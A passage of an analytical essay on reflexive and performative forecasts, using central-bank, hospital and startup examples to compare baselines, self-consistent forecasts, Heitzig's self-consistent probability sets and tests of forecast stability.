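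Any other inflation rate would start a spiral. If this year's target were 4 percent and inflation were 5, the bank would charge 4.5 percent interest. People would then have to expect 3.5 percent inflation next year, 1.5 points above that year's target, and the gap would grow by half every year after that. Economists usually assume that such spirals don't happen. So inflation this year depends on what the bank would do if it missed its target, even though it never misses.

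Publishing nothing can also affect the outcome. Suppose one Board would warn of a recession if it saw one coming, while another tends to go quiet in bad years. If neither publishes a forecast this January, firms will find the first Board's silence reassuring and the second's alarming, so "no forecast in January" means a different baseline for each Board.

In practice, readers may not pay much attention to such differences. Jain and Sutherland's *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?* (2020), a study of 23 countries, found that the interest-rate assumption behind a central bank's projections does not appear to have mattered much for private forecasts. That is some comfort to a central bank worried about how people will react to its choice of assumption, but it doesn't help the bank decide which of Galí's projections to publish.

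### Reflexive predictions

Philosophers call a prediction reflexive if it influences its own truth, and they have defined that influence by comparing what happens when the prediction is published with what would happen if it weren't. In 1963 Roger Buck discussed an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and use their land for other things, so the glut never comes.

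Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes Buck's four conditions for a reflexive prediction. First, the prediction would have had a different truth-value if its "dissemination status" had been different, for example if the economist who made it had kept it private. Second, that status was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that affected the outcome. Third, people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it. Fourth, something about the way it spread, or about the consequences, was abnormal or at least unexpected.

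The last condition matters to anyone who takes "fundamentals-only" to mean that no forecast is published. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, agreed with Buck that people who call a prediction reflexive are tacitly distinguishing normal conditions from perturbed ones. In Buck's example, it is natural to regard the wheat market without the forecast as normal. But if the Board has published a forecast every quarter for decades, not publishing one would be the disturbance. An economist could then argue that 25 percent is the undisturbed chance of a recession and that 10 percent is the chance in an abnormal year.

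In 1973 George Romanos proposed a broader definition, which doesn't mention belief. He called a prediction reflexive if the way someone formulates and spreads it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, points out that by "causal factor" Romanos means that spreading the prediction is sufficient, in the circumstances, to bring about the predicted event. That condition covers too much, because the event might have happened anyway. It also leaves out every case where chance plays a part.

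Kopec illustrates the second fault with an election. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each choose by tossing a coin. If an analyst says nothing, Jones wins only if all ten tosses favor him, a probability of 1 in 1,024. If she predicts on television that Jones will win, 18 more people turn out to vote for him, and Smith wins only if all ten tosses favor Smith. The broadcast turns Jones's near-certain defeat into a near-certain victory but does not guarantee it, so the prediction is not reflexive under Romanos's test.

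Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if spreading it makes the event more or less likely than it would otherwise be. In terms of the reaction function, a forecast p is weakly reflexive when R(p) differs from a, and R(p) − a measures its influence. For the startup, a forecast of 0.9 raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, and a forecast of 0.1 lowers it by 30.

To calculate what would happen without a prediction, though, Kopec conditions on no prediction being made. This does no harm in his examples, because he stipulates how everyone behaves with and without the prediction, but it could mislead someone who applied his formulas to historical records. Suppose the Board withholds half of its forecasts in strained years, as before, and its forecasts have no influence. Recessions then occur in about 8 percent of the years with a forecast and 30 percent of the years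 without one, so the forecasts would appear to prevent recessions.

Kopec is mainly concerned with what a successful prediction proves. In one of his examples, three people vote for either X or Y. An analyst has a theory that voter A will choose X, and she predicts that X will win. If she keeps quiet, all three toss coins. X then wins with probability 3/4 if A votes for X and 1/4 if A votes for Y, so a win for X favours her theory by three to one. If she announces her prediction and this persuades voter B to choose X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and a win for X favours her theory by only two to one. In another version, the announcement makes the probability of a win for X 3/4 if A votes for X and 1 if A votes for Y, so a win for X counts against her theory.

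### Comparing predictions before and after people believe them

Harel thinks that Romanos, Kopec and others focus on the wrong thing. Their definitions cover any effect of spreading a prediction, but he is interested in people believing a prediction and acting on it. He imagines a scholar who predicts how many articles will appear in a group of journals that publish work without editing or peer review. The prediction would have been one too high, but the scholar publishes it in one of these journals, which adds one to the total and makes it correct. The definitions count this prediction as self-fulfilling, although nobody has reacted to it or even believed it.

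The baseline removes all effects of publication, including those that don't depend on belief. For example, the loan contracts raise firms' interest rates when the Board's forecast exceeds 20 percent. The extra interest counts as a fundamental, but a forecast of what would happen if nothing were published leaves it out. To remove only the influence of belief, a forecaster would have to imagine that the Board published its number, the contracts took effect, and nobody changed their expectations.

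Harel's other objection is that scientists can't verify what would have happened if someone had not published a prediction. He instead compares a theory's predictions at different times. A theory is self-defeating for a group of people if its predictions of some quantity were true in an earlier period and false in a later one, and if the people believed the later predictions and therefore reacted in a way that was enough to make them false. A self-fulfilling theory meets the same conditions with "true" and "false" swapped. In the wheat example, an economist tests her theory privately and finds that it works. After she publishes it, farmers believe it and plant less, and the next prediction fails.

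Scientists can usefully check whether the predictions came true in each period. If the theory was already failing before anyone believed it, the farmers' reaction probably isn't to blame. But a theory can also stop working because of a drought or a new tax. To rule these out, an economist has to show that the farmers' reaction was enough to make the prediction false, and it is hard to see how she could do that without considering what would have happened if they had not reacted. Harel's approach lets her observe one part of this comparison, but she still needs the other part.

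It also requires a record from before people believed the theory. An economist might privately forecast a 25 percent chance of recession every year for many years, while recessions occur in only 10 percent of those years. If she then published her forecasts and the rate rose to 25 percent, she could learn a lot from the change. A Board that has always published its forecasts has no earlier period for comparison.

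### Whether the baseline is any use to the reader

Even a well-defined baseline may not answer the reader's question. Heitzig objects that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false for someone who has read an oracle's answer, and was already false when she asked, because she knew she would read it. If the outcome depends on what she believes, he argues, the answer describes a situation she is not in. The founder's company has a 0.4 chance in the case where nobody consults the oracle, but she has already consulted it.

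A statement with a false premise can still be true and worth knowing, such as "You would have missed the train if you had stopped for coffee". The objection is strongest when someone treats the baseline as a prediction of what will now happen. If investors treat 0.4 that way, the startup's chance falls to 0.31. If the oracle instead labels the figure "the chance if I had said nothing", investors may react differently, and the founder would also need to know how they react.

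Heitzig keeps the baseline in his proposal, in which the oracle reports a set of values. He requires the set to remain correct whichever part of it a reader relies on, even if she relies on none of it, so it always includes the baseline. Suppose the oracle has to report an interval, and the outcome of announcing a range always lies between the best and worst outcomes of announcing a single value from it. The interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that a reader would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly asking what would happen if the oracle published the latest answer. For the startup, this interval would run from 0.4 down to 0.1. If the company's chance were 0.82 with nothing published, the interval would run from 0.82 up to 0.9. A company close to the threshold of 0.8 could therefore get a hopeful or a gloomy answer depending on how the oracle interpreted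 silence.

### Counterfactual forecasts that help people decide

A strong case for counterfactual forecasts comes from public services. Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025) discusses a hospital that uses an algorithm to predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die. The algorithm rates patients with asthma as low-risk because in the past doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors send low-risk patients home, patients with asthma will lose the intensive care that kept their risk low.

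Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting two outcomes for each patient, Y¹ with treatment and Y⁰ without it. An ordinary forecast predicts only the outcome that occurs, which is:

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

D is 1 if the doctors treat the patient and 0 if they don't. The forecast therefore depends on a guess about what the doctors will do. Suppose a patient with asthma has a 5 percent risk of dying in hospital and a 20 percent risk at home. An algorithm trained on past patients will predict a risk of about 5 percent, and a doctor may conclude that the patient can safely go home. She would not make that mistake if she saw both figures.

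A self-consistent forecast would not help these patients much. Suppose doctors admit none of them if the predicted risk is zero and all of them if it is 20 percent, with the share admitted rising linearly in between. The reaction function is then R(p) = 20 − 0.75p, in percent, and the self-consistent forecast is about 11.4 percent. At that forecast, doctors admit 57 percent of the patients, and 11.4 percent of all the patients die, as predicted. That is more than twice the 5 percent who would die if doctors admitted everyone. Zezulka and Genin similarly object that an algorithm could achieve accuracy by giving these patients a middling risk, which would lead to middling care.

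Their other example is an employment office that predicts who will stay out of work for a long time. "This worker is at high risk" could mean that he will stay unemployed whatever the office does, or only if it doesn't help him. A caseworker who assumes the first may give his training place to someone else and so make the prediction come true. In earlier work with Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get places on the most effective courses, although they stood to benefit most. They also estimated each worker's prospects with and without training, and found that giving places to the highest-risk workers would narrow the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work without raising long-term unemployment overall.

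These counterfactuals concern treatment, not publication. The doctor reads both figures before deciding which of the two outcomes the patient will face, so Heitzig's objection doesn't apply. But the method assumes that reading the figures doesn't change them. Zezulka and Genin mention doctors who become complacent after learning that a patient will do well in hospital, and a patient who overhears his forecast and responds less well to treatment because it alarms him. They consider such effects unimportant if the people who decide on the treatment don't provide it, and either keep the predictions private or communicate them sensitively.

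This assumption is much less plausible when people throughout an economy read the forecast. A firm deciding whether to build a factory wants to know what its profits would be if it builds and if it doesn't. Both depend on how many other firms build, and those firms have read the same forecast. Zezulka and Genin deliberately consider only predictions about individuals and set such widespread effects aside.

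The baseline does help the Board with one decision, whether to publish a forecast at all. Before publishing, the Board can compare a 10 percent chance of recession if it stays silent with a 25 percent chance if it publishes a self-consistent forecast. Both options are still open at that point, and the Board may decide that the information is not worth 15 extra percentage points of risk. The baseline is less useful to newspaper readers, because by the time they see a forecast, the Board has already published it.

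### Questions with the same best answer after publication

For some questions, the choice between the baseline and a self-consistent forecast makes no difference. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that chooses its answer from a short list, which includes a blank. People read the answer, and the oracle later gets a score based on what happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would score best when the oracle leaves a blank also scores best when the oracle gives it and people react.

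Suppose someone asks the oracle whether there will be a recession, and the oracle scores one point for being right. Firms react to "no" as they would to a published forecast of 0 percent, and to "yes" as they would to 100 percent. The table shows how often each answer would be right in the recession example, in the same example when firms react more strongly, and when the question is whether the startup will succeed.

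| Question | "No", judged under silence | "Yes", judged under silence | "No", after publication | "Yes", after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, slope 0.6 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Recession, slope 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Startup | 60% | 40% | 95% | 95% |

With a slope of 0.6, "no" is the best answer whether or not the forecast is published, so the question is top answer preserving. With a slope of 0.9, the oracle would score best by announcing a recession and so causing one. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this the worst kind of question to ask, because the oracle would be determining the outcome more than describing it. The startup question isn't top answer preserving either. "No" is the better answer if nothing is published, but both answers are equally good after publication, so the oracle can give either one and thereby decide what happens to the company.

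Publishing the best answer to a top-answer-preserving question can still make that answer false. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's questions asks which company's shares will do best next week, and an answer scores higher the closer the chosen company comes to the top. Suppose that A would gain 8 percent, B 5 percent and C 2 percent if the oracle gave no answer, and that naming a company takes 4 points off its gain. If the oracle names A, A gains only 4 percent and comes second to B, so the answer is wrong. If it names B or C, that company comes last. A is therefore the best answer both under silence and after publication, which makes the question top-answer-preserving.

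Checking whether a yes-or-no question is top answer preserving requires estimating what would happen if the forecaster published "yes", published "no" or published nothing. This is much easier than estimating the whole reaction function. But yes-or-no answers are crude. The economist would answer "no" whether the chance of a recession was 10 percent or 25 percent.

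## Choosing the answer that depends least on the forecast

Once a founder has consulted the oracle, the future in which nobody consulted it is ruled out. She may still want its answer to influence her company as little as possible, and so ask for the answer that depends least on the forecast. At least three rules fit that request, and they give different answers for her startup.

| Rule | Answer for the startup | Right once published? | Does the answer change with the baseline? | Does it change with the way of measuring distance? |
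|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the number that leaves the outcome where silence would have left it | 0.49 | No | Yes | No |
| Publish the self-consistent forecast nearest the baseline | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use only variables that would matter without the forecast | Any number | Not necessarily | No | No |

### A number that changes nothing

The oracle can keep the startup's chance of success at its baseline by publishing a number that solves R(p) = 0.4. Because R rises steadily, there is only one such number, about 0.486, which we can call the neutral forecast. It overstates the startup's chance by nearly nine percentage points. Publishing the baseline of 0.4 is about as inaccurate, because the chance then falls to 0.31.

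In the recession example, the neutral forecast is zero, because 10 + 0.6p = 10 only when p is zero. To keep the chance of a recession at 10 percent, the economist would have to announce that a recession was impossible. If firms took the Board's silence as good news and the baseline were 8 percent, no forecast would be neutral, because even a forecast of zero would leave the chance two points above the baseline.

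The neutral forecast can also be uninformative. In Chan's election, where a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home, a forecast of 0.5 has no effect, whatever the candidate's real chances. Chan counts any report other than the uninfluenced probability as manipulation. If that probability is 0.9, an analyst who publishes it is honest by this standard, even though publishing it cuts the candidate's chance to 0.64. Publishing 0.5 instead would be manipulation, even though it wouldn't affect the outcome. Chan concedes that the idea of manipulation becomes unclear if every possible report changes the outcome, because the forecaster then can't avoid manipulating.

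Researchers have met the same difficulty in trying to stop AI systems from causing side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a common approach, which subtracts a penalty from the system's reward:

reward = task reward − λ × (distance from the baseline)

The baseline is usually what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The robot collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. They call this offsetting. Offsetting can be useful, as when a robot opens the front door to go shopping and then closes it so that the wind doesn't knock anything over.

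An oracle that publishes 0.486 is also offsetting. Like closing the door, this cancels a harm, in this case the harm that an answer of 0.4 would do. But it also gives the founder a wrong answer, when the oracle's task was to give a right one.

Suppose the oracle minimises its error plus λ times its influence on the outcome, both in percentage points. Publishing 0.1 gives a total of 30λ, because the forecast is accurate but lowers the company's chance by 30 points. Publishing 0.486 gives a total of 8.6, because the forecast has no influence but is off by 8.6 points. So 0.1 is best if λ is below about 0.29, 0.486 is best if λ is above it, and no other forecast is ever best. Somebody has to choose λ, the number of points of error that count as much as one point of influence, and the founder's request doesn't specify it.

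The neutral forecast also works only if people misunderstand it. Investors who know the oracle's rule can work back from 0.486 to the baseline of 0.4. If they then react as they would to a published 0.4, the company's chance still falls to 0.31.

### The nearest self-consistent forecast

If the founder insists on accuracy, only 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are left. A self-consistent forecast changes the outcome by its distance from the baseline, since R(p) − a equals p − a. Of the three, 0.1 has the least influence, because publishing it lowers the company's chance by 30 points, while publishing 0.8 or 0.9 raises it by 40 or 50.

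This choice is sensitive to small changes in the baseline. The point halfway between 0.1 and 0.8 is 0.45, so a baseline of 0.44 leads to 0.1 and a baseline of 0.46 leads to 0.8. If investors reacted slightly more optimistically to the oracle's silence, the published forecast could jump by 70 percentage points.

The result also depends on when the oracle is assumed to stop publishing. Lindner and colleagues compare a baseline in which the system never acts with one in which it stops acting now. Under the second baseline, if the oracle published 0.9 last month and investors still go by that figure, publishing nothing this month leaves the chance at 0.9, so 0.9 is the answer with the least influence. If it published 0.1 last month, the answer is 0.1. An oracle using this baseline would keep repeating whichever self-consistent forecast it published first.

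Percentage points are only one way to measure distance. A doctor might use ratios, and say that a treatment halves the risk of death. Statisticians often use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| How far the forecast moves the outcome from 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In percentage points | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0.1 |
| As a factor in the chance of success | 4 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.8 |
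| As a factor in the chance of failure | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 0.1 |
| As a factor in the odds | 6 | 6 | 13.5 | 0.1 and 0.8 tie |

With ratios, the founder gets 0.8 if she asks about success and 0.1 if she asks about failure, though these are the same question. Odds treat success and failure alike, but they produce an exact tie. I see no reason in the idea of "fundamentals" to prefer one of these scales.

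None of them considers what the founder wants, either. Lindner and colleagues argue that a measure of side effects needs some notion of value, since some side effects are good. The founder is unlikely to agree that losing 30 points is a smaller imposition than gaining 50. But an oracle that weighed her gains against her losses would be choosing her future for her, and she asked for the answer that depends least on the forecast partly to prevent that.

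### Using only variables that would matter anyway

The third rule lets the oracle use only information about things that would affect the company if nobody published a forecast, such as the quality of the product and the size of the market. This rules out using a coin toss. The rule is close to the minimal state variable (MSV) criterion and has the same weakness, which is that it doesn't determine whether to choose 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9.

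It also doesn't stop the forecast from amplifying the fundamentals. Suppose a better product adds one percentage point to the company's chance of success whatever the oracle publishes, even if it publishes nothing. The baseline rises from 40 to 41 percent. The lowest self-consistent forecast rises from 10 to about 12 percent, and the highest from 90 to about 93.4 percent. So the forecast roughly doubles the effect of the improvement in the lowest case and more than triples it in the highest.

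Information about fundamentals has the same problem. In Morris and Shin's model, people overreact to the public estimate even though it is only a noisy measurement of the economy. Similar concerns have arisen about wage and trade figures, which are about as close to pure fundamentals as published numbers can get. Morris and Shin mention that some observers blamed flawed British earnings data for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998. Australia began publishing its trade figures quarterly instead of monthly because officials felt that noise in the monthly figures was making markets too volatile.

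A forecaster who wants an answer that doesn't depend on the forecast can change the question instead of the inputs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of Covid-19. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works, every forecast of that chance is wrong. But a forecaster can safely say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. The chance of many infections given the officials' response doesn't depend on what she publishes, a property Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance.

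Suppose a forecast affects the startup only by changing whether investors fund it, and the startup has a 95 percent chance of success with funding and a 5 percent chance without it. The oracle can publish both figures and remain right however investors react. If it publishes nothing, the chance that investors fund the startup is about 39 percent, which gives the baseline 40 percent chance of success.

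This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response. If a gloomy report also makes the founder work less hard, the two figures can be wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster who knows only which variables affect which can't be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists unless the response blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. One of the two figures also always goes untested, because investors either fund the company or don't.

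Even a perfect conditional forecast can change the outcome. Investors who read "95 percent if funded" will probably fund the company, which raises its chance from 40 percent to 95. Publication affects whether the company is funded, but not whether the conditional forecast is true.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Any way of choosing among several correct forecasts is somewhat arbitrary, so Heitzig wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities, with a rule written in advance to determine which set. Software outside the predicting network would apply the rule. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) similarly leaves such decisions to separate code with explicit, audited criteria.

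The proposal first extends the reaction function from numbers to sets. Let f(C) be the probability of the event when the oracle reports the set C. If C contains a single number p, then f(C) is R(p). If C is empty, the oracle gives no answer, and f(C) is the baseline a.

Readers may not use the whole set. An optimistic investor who sees "0.1, 0.8 or 0.9" may remember only the 0.9, and a cautious one may ignore the report. Heitzig therefore considers every subset of C, including the empty one, and collects the outcomes that they would lead to:

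F(C) = the set of all f(C′), where C′ is any subset of C

He calls C strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. The report must then remain right whichever part of it people rely on, and every number in it must be one that some part of it would lead to.

Such a set always exists, however people react. F never shrinks when C grows, because a larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any operation with this property on a complete lattice has a least fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every group of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Sets of probabilities ordered by inclusion form one, because any group of them has an intersection and a union.

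To prove this, call a set C of probabilities closed under F if F(C) lies inside C. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 is closed under F, so at least one such set exists. Let L be the intersection of all such sets.

1. L lies inside every set C that is closed under F, so F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this holds for every such C, F(L) lies inside L.
2. Applying F to both sides, F(F(L)) lies inside F(L). So F(L) is itself closed under F, and L must lie inside it.
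3. Each of L and F(L) therefore lies inside the other, so F(L) = L. Every other strongly self-consistent set is closed under F and so contains L.

Heitzig proposes having the oracle report L, the smallest set that meets his condition. When people don't react to forecasts, L contains only the ordinary probability.

The rule also works where no single forecast is right. In the bank example, the chance of failure is 10 percent if a forecast of 50 percent or more triggers a rescue, and 90 percent otherwise. Suppose the government does nothing if nobody publishes a forecast, so the baseline is 90 percent. Starting from the empty set, the first step gives {90}. Someone might rely on the 90, which would lead to a rescue and lower the chance to 10 percent, so the second step gives {10, 90}. Relying on the 10 would mean no rescue, which leads back to 90. If the government reads both numbers, it still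 either rescues the bank or doesn't, so the chance is again 10 or 90, and the process stops.

The oracle therefore reports "10 or 90 percent", which is right and tells people something useful.

In other cases, the process never stops, and the sets can grow very quickly because a set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets. Heitzig proves that the sets converge on the smallest solution if the reaction is continuous and the oracle reports only sets that contain their own limits. If the oracle reports only ranges with endpoints rounded outwards to, say, two decimal places, the search is finite.

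### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A scattered set of numbers would be an odd thing to give a founder, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that must report an interval. After each step, the oracle fills any gaps between the lowest and highest values. He proves that the smallest suitable interval then has a simple form under two conditions:

- The reaction function R is continuous and never falls as the published number rises.
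- Reporting a range never leads to an outcome outside the span of outcomes that its individual values would lead to. He calls this the no-overshoot condition.

The interval then runs from the baseline a to p*, the limit of the sequence a, R(a), R(R(a)) and so on. For the recession, the sequence starts 10, 16, 19.6, 21.8 and rises toward 25, so the Board would report "10 to 25 percent". For the startup, it starts 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and falls toward 0.1.

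The sequence can't pass a self-consistent forecast. If x is below 0.8 and R never decreases, then R(x) is at most R(0.8), which is 0.8. A founder who starts from the baseline of 0.4 and keeps revising her estimate will never reach 0.8 or 0.9, and Heitzig thinks this is a good reason to leave them out.

The first condition excludes self-defeating forecasts. In the election, publishing the baseline of 0.9 cuts the candidate's chance to 0.64, and publishing 0.64 would raise it to about 0.87. The smallest interval is therefore 0.64 to 0.9. The self-consistent forecast, 0.777, is near the middle of this interval instead of at the end.

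Heitzig rejects a seemingly simpler rule, which would run the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable self-consistent forecast. If the startup's baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable forecast would be 0.9, so the oracle would report 0.6 to 0.9. But an investor who took the 0.6 seriously would help bring about a chance of 0.54, which is outside the interval. Repeated revision would then lead down to 0.1, so the founder would never reach 0.9 from the baseline.

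The rule would also switch from 0.1 to 0.9 when the baseline passed their midpoint, 0.5, even though nothing happens to the company there and the real threshold is 0.8. Heitzig's last objection is that choosing the nearest value means optimising a measure of distance, which is the kind of discretion the proposal was meant to remove.

His own rule also jumps, but at 0.8, where the company's prospects really do divide. I find this convincing as an argument against distance but less so as a defence of the result, because it assumes that people reason from the baseline. Investors who start instead from a rumour that the oracle is about to publish 0.9 will end up at 0.9.

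### What the oracle would tell the founder

To calculate the startup's set without restricting it to intervals, Heitzig has to say how people react to several numbers at once. He assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the company's chance towards 0.4:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × R(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

Here w is the distance between the lowest and highest numbers in C, and m is their midpoint. Starting from the empty set, the oracle gets 0.40. Relying on 0.40 leads to 0.31. Relying on 0.31 alone then leads to 0.23, and relying on both 0.31 and 0.40 leads to 0.27. The process goes on to fill the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, but above that it adds only isolated points, such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. The resulting set contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9.

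Heitzig attributes the gaps to overshoot, and his formula does break the no-overshoot condition. The company's chance would be about 0.945 if the oracle published 0.98, and 0.95 if it published 1. If the oracle published the range from 0.98 to 1, the chance would be about 0.941, below both, because the pull towards 0.4 is stronger than the small difference between the two values.

But this happens only for ranges above 0.9, and the oracle's set stays well below them. Between 0.1 and 0.4 the formula satisfies the condition. The gaps arise instead because strong self-consistency excludes numbers that no reading of the report leads to. The most hopeful number in the set is 0.40, and relying on it leads to 0.31, so no reading leads to 0.35. Heitzig gives another case in which the condition holds and the set still has gaps.

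An oracle that has to report an interval fills in the gaps between values and gives the founder "0.1 to 0.4". This also holds for Heitzig's formula, even though the formula breaks one of the theorem's conditions elsewhere.

The founder might fairly complain that nobody has told her about 0.9. Heitzig offers an even-handed variant that includes it: the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the startup, this set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. It doesn't depend on which side of 0.8 the baseline falls, but it is too wide to give her much guidance. Heitzig regards the choice between the two variants as a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better. Both follow a fixed rule, so neither lets the oracle steer the outcome, but whoever picks the rule still decides whether the founder reads a pessimistic report or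 a vague one.

The two reports would also affect her company differently. Under Heitzig's formula, publishing "0.1 to 0.4" gives it a 22 percent chance of success, and publishing "0.1 to 0.9" gives it 41 percent. Each result lies inside its published range, as it should. The smallest set, though it commits to least, therefore lowers the company's chance by 18 points compared with publishing nothing, while the even-handed set leaves it almost unchanged.

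### How people react to ranges

That comparison rests on an invented formula, but experiments with central-bank forecasts give some idea of how people really react to ranges. In *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, Rholes and Petersen (2020) had groups of seven people forecast inflation in a laboratory economy where their forecasts helped determine it. When the simulated central bank published nothing, about 14 percent of inexperienced participants forecast the next period's inflation as if they were fully rational. The share was 86 percent when the bank published a single projected path, and 57 percent when it published the path with a range around it.

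People also trusted the projections less when each was alone in an economy. Rholes and Petersen conclude that projections work mainly by helping people coordinate. Giving a range weakened that effect but left much of it in place, which fits the direction of Heitzig's formula, if not its details.

Unlike the central bank's range, which had a line through the middle, Heitzig's has no preferred value, but readers may well supply one. In a survey of the British public reported in *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), about 80 percent of respondents could pick out the most likely value from any of six kinds of chart, all of which showed central values in some form. When a chart showed only a single forecast line, without its uncertainty, more than three quarters still gave a specific probability that inflation would fall in a given range.

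Strong self-consistency allows for readers who reduce the range to a single number. Someone who takes the midpoint of "0.1 to 0.4" relies on 0.25, which leads to a chance of about 0.18, still inside the range. A harder problem is that the interval looks like a margin of error. A founder who reads it that way will conclude that the oracle is unsure about her company, when the width comes from how people react to the forecast and the oracle may know R exactly.

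### Whether the range separates the two parts

In the recession example, the interval of 10 to 25 percent appears to be what the reporter wanted, because it shows the 15 points that the forecast itself adds, which a single forecast of 25 percent would leave out.

A self-consistent forecast isn't necessarily self-fulfilling. In the comments on an Alignment Forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a reader notes that a correct forecast of sunrise isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the sun would have risen anyway. The reply suggests that the term should perhaps apply only when at least two self-consistent forecasts are possible. That would exclude the recession, which has only one self-consistent forecast, even though most of its 25 percent is self-fulfilled. A range that includes the baseline handles both cases better, because it is a single number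 for the sunrise and spans 15 points for the recession.

But the reporter can do the subtraction only if she knows which end is the baseline. "0.1 to 0.4" describes the founder's company, which has a 0.4 chance if the oracle stays silent and a 0.1 chance if forecasts guide people. It would also describe a company with a 0.1 chance under silence that forecasts could raise to 0.4. Heitzig's set doesn't distinguish the two companies, even though the first founder should hope that nobody consults the oracle and the second should hope that many people do. The oracle could label the two ends, but it would then also have to predict how people react to the labels.

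The width can also mislead. It measures how far repeated revision would move people from the baseline, which may be much less than a forecast could move them. Take Chan's straight-line formula with a baseline of 0.4 and a drift of 0.9 towards the published forecast. The baseline is self-consistent, so Heitzig's oracle reports the single number 0.4, as it would for a company that no forecast could affect. But publishing 0.9 would raise this company's chance of success to 0.85.

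## Choosing a forecast that survives small changes

A founder who wants one number instead of a range might ask the oracle for a forecast that survives small changes, reasoning that a figure based on solid facts should withstand them. The change could be to the published number, to one forecast in a series, or to the world itself. Each requires a different test, and all three tests depend on s, the slope of the reaction function at the forecast.

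| Test | What changes slightly | What has to happen | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatness | The published number | The outcome barely moves | s is near 0 |
| Recovery | One forecast in a series | Later forecasts return to the old value | s is between −1 and 1 |
| Steadiness | The world | The self-consistent forecast moves little | 1/(1 − s) is small |

In the recession example, the self-consistent forecast is 25 percent and the slope is 0.6, which is not very flat. If the Board publishes 26 percent by mistake, the chance of a recession rises to 25.6 percent, a little more than half as far as the forecast moved.

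To see how the forecast recovers from an error, suppose each new forecast repeats the chance the last one produced. After the mistaken 26, the Board publishes 25.6, then 25.36, then about 25.2. Each round multiplies the error by s, so it shrinks toward zero.

To see how steady the self-consistent forecast is, suppose trouble at the banks adds one percentage point to the chance of a recession, whatever the Board publishes. As in the one-equation model, the forecast then moves by 1/(1 − s) points, where s is the slope. With a slope of 0.6, it moves by 2.5 points.

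The tests can disagree, most obviously when a forecast is self-defeating. With a slope of −3, an extra point of trouble moves the self-consistent forecast by only a quarter of a point, because people's reaction offsets the rest. But each round of repeated forecasting triples any error, so the forecasts alternate between too high and too low by growing amounts. With the hospital's milder slope of −0.75, the swings shrink. An algorithm that starts by predicting a 20 percent death rate then predicts 5, 16.3, 7.8 and 14.1 percent, gradually approaching 11.4.

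### The startup under each test

| Published chance | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting chance | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Slope | 0.49 | 1.17 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Recovers from a small error? | Yes | No | Yes | Not self-consistent |
| Points moved per point of change in the world | 2.0 | −6.1 | 4.9 | Not self-consistent |

The reaction function is flattest at p = 1, so an oracle that chose its forecast only for flatness would tell the founder that success was certain, when her chance would then be 0.95. Among correct forecasts, the function is flattest at 0.1.

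The recovery test rules out 0.8, where errors grow, but leaves both 0.1 and 0.9. Small errors shrink faster at 0.1, falling to a tenth of their size in four rounds, compared with about ten rounds at 0.9. The 0.1 forecast is also steadier. So if the founder insists on accuracy, choosing by either speed or steadiness gives her the bleak forecast, because investors' pessimism about this company happens to be more stable than their optimism.

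The figures in the last row of the table hold only for very small changes, so they don't show how fragile the forecast of 0.9 is. Suppose the product gets slightly worse, lowering the company's chance by the same amount at every published forecast. If the drop is 0.4 of a percentage point, the highest self-consistent forecast falls from 90 to about 87 percent. If the drop is half a point, the two upper self-consistent forecasts disappear, and the only one left is about 9 percent. This can't be predicted from the slope at 0.9. The low forecast would disappear only if the company's chance improved by more than 9 percentage points at every forecast.

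Recovery has a similar limit. The forecasts return to 0.9 after a downward error of 9 points but not after one of 11, because 0.79 is below 0.8. A founder who asks for a forecast that survives "small" changes therefore needs to specify the largest change it should survive.

### Stable forecasts that are mostly self-fulfilled

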